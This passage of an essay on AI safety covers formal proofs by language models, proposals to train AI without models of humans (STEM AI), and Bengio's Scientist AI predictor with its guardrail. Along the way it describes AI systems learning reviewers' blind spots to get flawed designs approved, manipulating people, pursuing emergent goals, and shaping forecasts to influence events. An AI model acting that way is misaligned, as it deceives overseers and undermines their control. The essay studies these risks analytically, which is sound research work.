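For each list of numbers, exactly one result meets all four conditions. A network that has to produce a program and a proof that the program meets the conditions gains nothing from modeling whoever wrote the conditions. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models. If a language model makes something up, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

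A project by Anthropic and a company called Theorem shows how far this can go. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether any makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof establishes that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A separate program, the kernel of the proof system Rocq, checked the proofs, which assume a simplified model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

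This strongly supports the reply. Almost everyone wants software not to crash, so the researchers could apply the same requirement to 123 libraries without finding out what each library's users were trying to do. But the result doesn't show that a network without models of people could have done the work, because Claude learned from human text.

The no-crash requirement is also very weak. A version of `top3` that always returns an empty list never crashes, and neither does the version that returns the three lowest scores. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools seldom detect them because nothing visibly fails. This matters even in the verification project, where Claude also repaired bugs it found. A repair that returned an empty list would satisfy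 the requirement, so something else has to rule it out, such as further tests or an understanding of the library's purpose.

Two other parts of the project used more demanding specifications. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its data format. In the other part, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases. A proof can't determine whether they matter, because that depends on what people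 will use the interpreter for. In both parts, people had already spent years deciding what the software should do, whereas most requests for new software come without such a standard.

New specifications are easy to get wrong. Without the third condition for `top3`, a program could return `[1000, 1000, 1000]` for a list of numbers below 1,000 and still satisfy the other three. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, gives an example in which a language model wrote a specification that required a number k to be less than the number of distinct elements in a list, which wrongly excluded valid cases where the two were equal.

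*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three checks on such work: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to something in the specification, and whether the specification expresses what the person wanted. A program can perform the first two, but a proof can pass both even if the specification is true of every program, and the paper's automatic check does not detect this. The third check depends on the person, just as experts had to confirm that Mathlib's formula was the Riemann hypothesis.

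Practitioners report that much of the work now lies in specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and the choice of assumptions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs. People had to compare every line with the informal meaning in a research paper, and spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions to make them readable enough to check.

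A specification therefore divides programming into writing the specification and writing code that meets it. The code can be written without a model of agents, however difficult it is. Turning "show the best players" into four conditions does require such a model, unless the user writes the conditions. A language model could draft them and show the user what they imply, for instance that two tied players will both appear. The user could then correct a wrong guess, but a language model that also modeled the user's purpose would need fewer corrections and could select which cases to raise.

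## Could systems trained only on agent-free tasks be useful enough?

Weather forecasts, protein structures and machine-checked proofs are very valuable, and a network can produce them with little or no information about people. Some researchers have asked whether developers could rely on such networks, at least until they know how to make more general systems safe.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for trying to build safe AI without human models. They thought researchers were neglecting practical ways to do this. Human models, in their sense, are models of what people want or approve of, or of how people think, which makes them a narrower category than agent models. A chess program that assumes its opponent will play well has a model of an agent, but not of humans in particular.

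### The case for keeping people out

One of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns is how people check a system's work. Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport, and half of the system's designs are good. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the good designs and 10 percent of the flawed ones, so 90 percent of approved designs are good. A system that models the reviewers may learn which flaws they miss. If 60 percent of its flawed designs win approval and the other rates stay the same, only 60 percent of approved designs are good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

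Even if a system has no human models, developers who keep rebuilding it until its designs look right may end up selecting a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than it would be with human models, because it acts only when developers reject a version.

They also worry about implementation mistakes. If a bug reverses the sign of a system's objective, the result is probably less harmful when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns human preferences. A system that models human psychology well is also better equipped to manipulate people, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

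Kumar and Garrabrant's last concern is close to the human-modelling argument. People are agents, so a system that predicts their preferences well is more likely to contain agent-like parts. Kumar and Garrabrant think this increase in risk is small, so most of their case would hold even if Cohen and Hutter are right that predicting planners doesn't give a network dangerous goals. If training rewards approval, a network with no goals of its own can still produce designs that exploit the reviewers' blind spots.

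### What such a system would lack

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. Someone has to turn what people want into a task that doesn't mention people, as with the four conditions for `top3`, without the system's help. Even a system that could prove any theorem couldn't identify which theorems would improve people's lives. Tasks also contain traces of the people who set them, and modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

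Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, discussed these difficulties with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah first argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, so people could train a physics system without teaching it much about themselves. Garrabrant pointed out that many safety methods have people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, and that these judgements contain information about the judges. Shah agreed and guessed, using figures he admitted were made up, that such feedback might increase the information about humans tenfold in a physics system but by only 1 percent in a sales system.

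To keep a system ignorant of people, developers would therefore have to give up human oversight of its reasoning, and that oversight might do more for safety than the ignorance does. An automatic checker such as Lean can replace some of it, but Lean checks only the finished proof, not the process that produced it, so it couldn't reveal that a prover had aims of its own.

Garrabrant answered that a system's ignorance of people makes a different kind of oversight easier. Inspectors may be able to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but it is much harder to tell whether a system that thinks about people is trying to understand them or manipulate them. This is a good reason for a clear boundary, but researchers can't yet enforce one. The interpretability studies of weather, protein and theorem-proving networks didn't look for models of agents, and nobody knows how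 often the available methods would find them.

Shah also doubted that the ignorance would last. If a system far more capable than people had goals, it would have a reason to learn about anyone who could interfere with those goals, and might learn quickly. Keeping people out of training doesn't guarantee a system without goals, since the Sokoban network acquired something like an objective without any human data.

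### STEM AI

A year after Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Evan Hubinger, who led the work on the human-modelling argument, assessed a concrete version of their idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Under this proposal, which he called STEM AI, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger judged all 11 proposals on the same four criteria.

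| Criterion | What it asks | Verdict on STEM AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Would a model with the best possible training score be safe? | Probably not |
| Inner alignment | Would training produce a model that pursues the intended objective? | Unclear |
| Training competitiveness | Could a leading team afford this training without losing its lead? | Depends on how hard science is to learn compared with language |
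| Performance competitiveness | Could the model do what people want advanced AI for? | A major doubt, though science alone could be very valuable |

*Summarised from Hubinger.*

The first verdict reflects Hubinger's expectation that even a system that only solves science problems would, if it were the best possible solver, have goals that bring it into conflict with people, such as acquiring resources. The hope was that real training would stop short of producing such a solver, and that the system's lack of human models would help.

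Restricting the subjects a model reasons about isn't enough, because it could still create another model that reasons about other subjects. Hubinger suggested that developers could either try to prevent learned optimizers altogether or allow only "myopic" ones, which choose each output by a fixed standard and ignore its later consequences. Preventing learned optimizers would probably make the model much less capable, since search is useful for hard proofs and puzzles. It would also require a way to tell search from prediction. Hubinger noted that any model able to answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to do some optimization to find the answer.

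STEM AI also can't help with alignment research, a problem Hubinger found in none of the other ten proposals. Its safety depends on not modeling people, so it can't work on how to make AI systems do what people want. It could therefore produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggested directing STEM AI towards technologies that might help indirectly, such as human brain simulation.

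This verdict is a little too broad, because some safety work is purely technical. A prover trained without human text could in principle show that the software around an AI system has no memory errors, as Claude did for 123 libraries. But it would need some concept of deception to judge whether another model was deceiving its users.

### How the expectations turned out

Hubinger mentioned protein folding and theorem proving as fields where machine learning was already advancing. Specialised models have done at least as well as an optimist could have hoped in protein folding and weather forecasting. Such models don't have to be large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a protein model with 111 million weights that beat the previous leading methods on a standard benchmark, and a genomics model with 200 million weights that beat a model with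 40 billion.

However, each of these models does only one thing, such as forecasting the weather (GraphCast) or predicting protein structures (AlphaFold). Hubinger had in mind a system that could work across the sciences, and the systems that now come closest are general language models trained on human text.

Theorem proving shows the change most clearly. In 2024 AlphaGeometry, which was trained on no human text, was far better than GPT-4 at suggesting constructions for geometry problems. Two years later, a general language model could solve nearly every problem in a large collection from the Putnam competition. Weather and protein researchers have large collections of measurements to train on, but the ideas needed for advanced mathematics exist mostly in what mathematicians have written.

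Companies have spent far more on general language models than anyone has spent on provers like AlphaGeometry, so this comparison isn't a fair test of agent-free training. But it is relevant to Hubinger's question about competitiveness, because a team building STEM AI today would have to match the abilities of general models without the text that gave those models much of their knowledge.

### Taking people out of the text

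Developers might try to filter people out of the training text. They can already filter out a subject. In 2025, in a project called Deep Ignorance, Kyle O'Brien and co-workers used a list of keywords and then a trained classifier to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks and were hard to teach the missing material, even with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of it.

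Text about people is much harder to filter out of training data than text about a narrow subject. Suppose a filter misses 1 percent of the text it is meant to remove. If the subject makes up 0.1 percent of a 500-billion-token dataset, only 5 million tokens about it remain. If almost all the text concerns people in some way, the same filter leaves nearly 5 billion tokens about people and hardly any other text.

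It isn't even clear what the filter should look for. A chemistry textbook may never mention a person's goals, but its author chose each example to prevent a misunderstanding. A network can predict the next paragraph better if it estimates what readers should already know. Tice and colleagues' filter targeted only text about AI and evil non-human minds, and it left text about ordinary people throughout the training data.

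O'Brien and co-workers also found that their models could use the missing information when it appeared in the input. The same would probably apply to a capable system trained without data about people. If users described their colleagues or pasted in their emails, a system that learns well from its input could begin to model those colleagues without further training. Developers who want to keep the system ignorant of people therefore also have to restrict its input after training.

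### Starting from abstract data

The alternative is to leave out human text and develop general ability through other training. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training in computer-generated virtual worlds. Shah thought that learning to reason from scratch might require something like evolution, and that learning from humans would be much easier. Garrabrant also acknowledged a safety drawback, since a system that invented its own way of reasoning might be harder for people to understand.

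Cellular automata offer a simple test of what a network can learn from data that involves no people. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each on or off, that all change together. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules. In 2024 Shiyang Zhang and co-workers trained networks to predict such automata, then tested how well the networks adapted to reasoning puzzles and to predicting chess moves. Networks trained on complex rules did better than those trained on trivial ones, and often better than those trained on highly chaotic ones.

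In 2025 Michael Hu and co-workers tried something similar with language. They first trained a model with 1 billion parameters on an artificial language whose symbols must pair up like brackets, then trained it on ordinary text. It reached the same loss as a model trained only on ordinary text, using 33 percent fewer tokens.

Data that contain no people can thus provide some of what helps a network learn from human text. But Hu and co-workers' model still needed most of the usual text, and it presumably learned about people from that text as any other model would. A more demanding test would train a network on the abstract data, then on machine-made mathematics and simulated physics, without ever adding human text, and then give it new kinds of science problems.

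### Predicting people without imitating them

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a different answer, a system called Scientist AI that learns about people but doesn't learn to act like them. They argue that an AI system is dangerous in the relevant way only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent, but with very little ability to act on the world and no preferences about outcomes.

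The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. If D is the data and T is a theory, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x, D) = Σ_T P(y | x, T) · P(T | D).

Theories get more weight if they fit the data well and can be stated briefly. Averaging their predictions guards against overconfidence. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally brief, but one predicts that a new chemical is harmless while the other gives it a 40 percent chance of causing harm. The average is 20 percent, whereas a network that had settled on the first theory would predict no risk.

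Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify that a program rewrites each source before training to separate what someone claimed from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026), which gives Scientist AI a supervisory role within a larger design, uses the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data would record that the company made this statement on a certain date, and the system would separately estimate whether the product is safe.

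For example, suppose half of all such products are safe. Companies with safe products always call them safe, and companies with unsafe products do so 80 percent of the time. A network that imitates companies should call the product safe with probability 0.9. But Scientist AI, after reading a company's statement that its product is safe, should give a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, that the statement is true.

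To get this right, the system has to represent why a company would call its unsafe product safe. The training task is far from agent-free, because it rewards good models of people's goals, including their reasons to deceive. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but claim that a system can represent all these goals without having goals of its own.

They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of the system's answers may not influence its training. Developers fix the data in advance and never reward an answer for what users do with it. They may not even choose the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because a forecaster can improve its record by influencing events. Observations made after release can be added only to a later version's training data.

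Ordinary training to predict the next word in fixed text already comes close to this. The larger departures from current practice are separating claims from facts and leaving out any later reinforcement learning that rewards effects on users.

A separate program releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a given harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, then compares the log odds. If the probability of harm is 1 percent with the answer and 0.1 percent without it, the log odds differ by about 2.3. If the limit on that difference is 1, the program withholds the answer.

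### Would the predictor stay disinterested?

The main result of the 2026 paper is a bound on the chance that training produces a predictor that would be dangerous even behind this guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training has favoured some over others, and let C be the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Then

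P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, for example, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

They expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many wrong answers, or very large errors, that fit together. If a disaster required 40 missed warnings, and a randomly chosen predictor missed each one independently with probability 0.1, it would miss all 40 with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. The theorem assumes this, though, and they support the assumption with arguments rather than measurements.

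I think C is the weak point. Errors in a trained network are often not independent, because one feature can affect answers on many subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad car advice made it malicious in general, although no example rewarded general malice. If training happened to produce a feature that lowered the predictor's estimates of harm, all 40 warnings could fail together. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a bias would make the predictor less accurate, so training would work against it. This is convincing for familiar dangers, but less so for situations that no one has been in, where the data contain little to correct the bias.

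The guarantee is also relative to the ideal Bayesian answer, so that answer must itself be safe. A prior that favours short theories resembles the universal prior, and Christiano argued that programs containing intelligent beings may make up much of that prior's weight. Bengio and colleagues expect theories with such hidden actors to be rare, but the bound doesn't rule them out. They also acknowledge that a network might encode beliefs it can't express in words, which checks on its stated reasoning would miss.

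Accuracy alone can't always determine what the system should predict. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if a trusted forecaster calls it sound. If the forecaster predicts failure, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would both be correct once published, so a predictor free to choose between them could determine whether the bank fails. The 2025 design avoids this by having the system predict what would happen if it had no influence. In the later design, the predictor estimates the effect of publishing each forecast, and the separate program chooses which to publish, following rules people can inspect.

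In a forum comment on the 2025 paper, Raymond D doubted that such a system would lack situational awareness, because a powerful hypothesis generator would probably form hypotheses about itself. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, also calls it philosophically difficult to suppose that an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 version doesn't rely on this assumption, since it explicitly includes the effects of the system's own answers among the things to predict.

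Raymond D also thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as some program plays the highest-rated move. This is a good example because Leela's network is very nearly such a classifier. A network whose ratings depend only on the position still differs from one that adjusts its ratings to get a particular move played, and consequence-invariant training is meant to produce the first kind. But the ratings reflect the goal of winning either way, and the program that plays the moves will pursue it.

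### From predictor to agent

Many customers want AI systems that act. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two ways to meet that demand. In the near term, the predictor could check the actions of ordinary AI agents and block those likely to cause harm. Later, it could become an agent itself. A program would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and then carry out the best one.

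The user would then supply an explicit goal, just as the rules of chess supply AlphaZero's. However, the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, and the paper excludes the safety of agents built on it. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can extend the guarantee to agents. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse, which becomes a greater danger when anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by asking it what to do next.

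Unlike STEM AI, Scientist AI could help with alignment research, because it would understand people and could reason about deception, and it could also interpret vague requests. Its usefulness in practice is unknown. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions but reports no results from them. LawZero's *Research* page describes the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and a study of whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations. None of these publications reports training a Scientist AI.

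Cost is a large part of the difficulty. According to Wiblin, LawZero has raised about 35 million dollars, while a model to rival the best would cost billions, and critics fear that it would arrive too late to matter. Developers could save money by further training an existing language model, as LawZero plans to do in the short term to build a guardrail. But such a model has already learned to imitate people, and the further training would have to remove the behavior it learned that way. The full design is meant to avoid this problem by starting from scratch.
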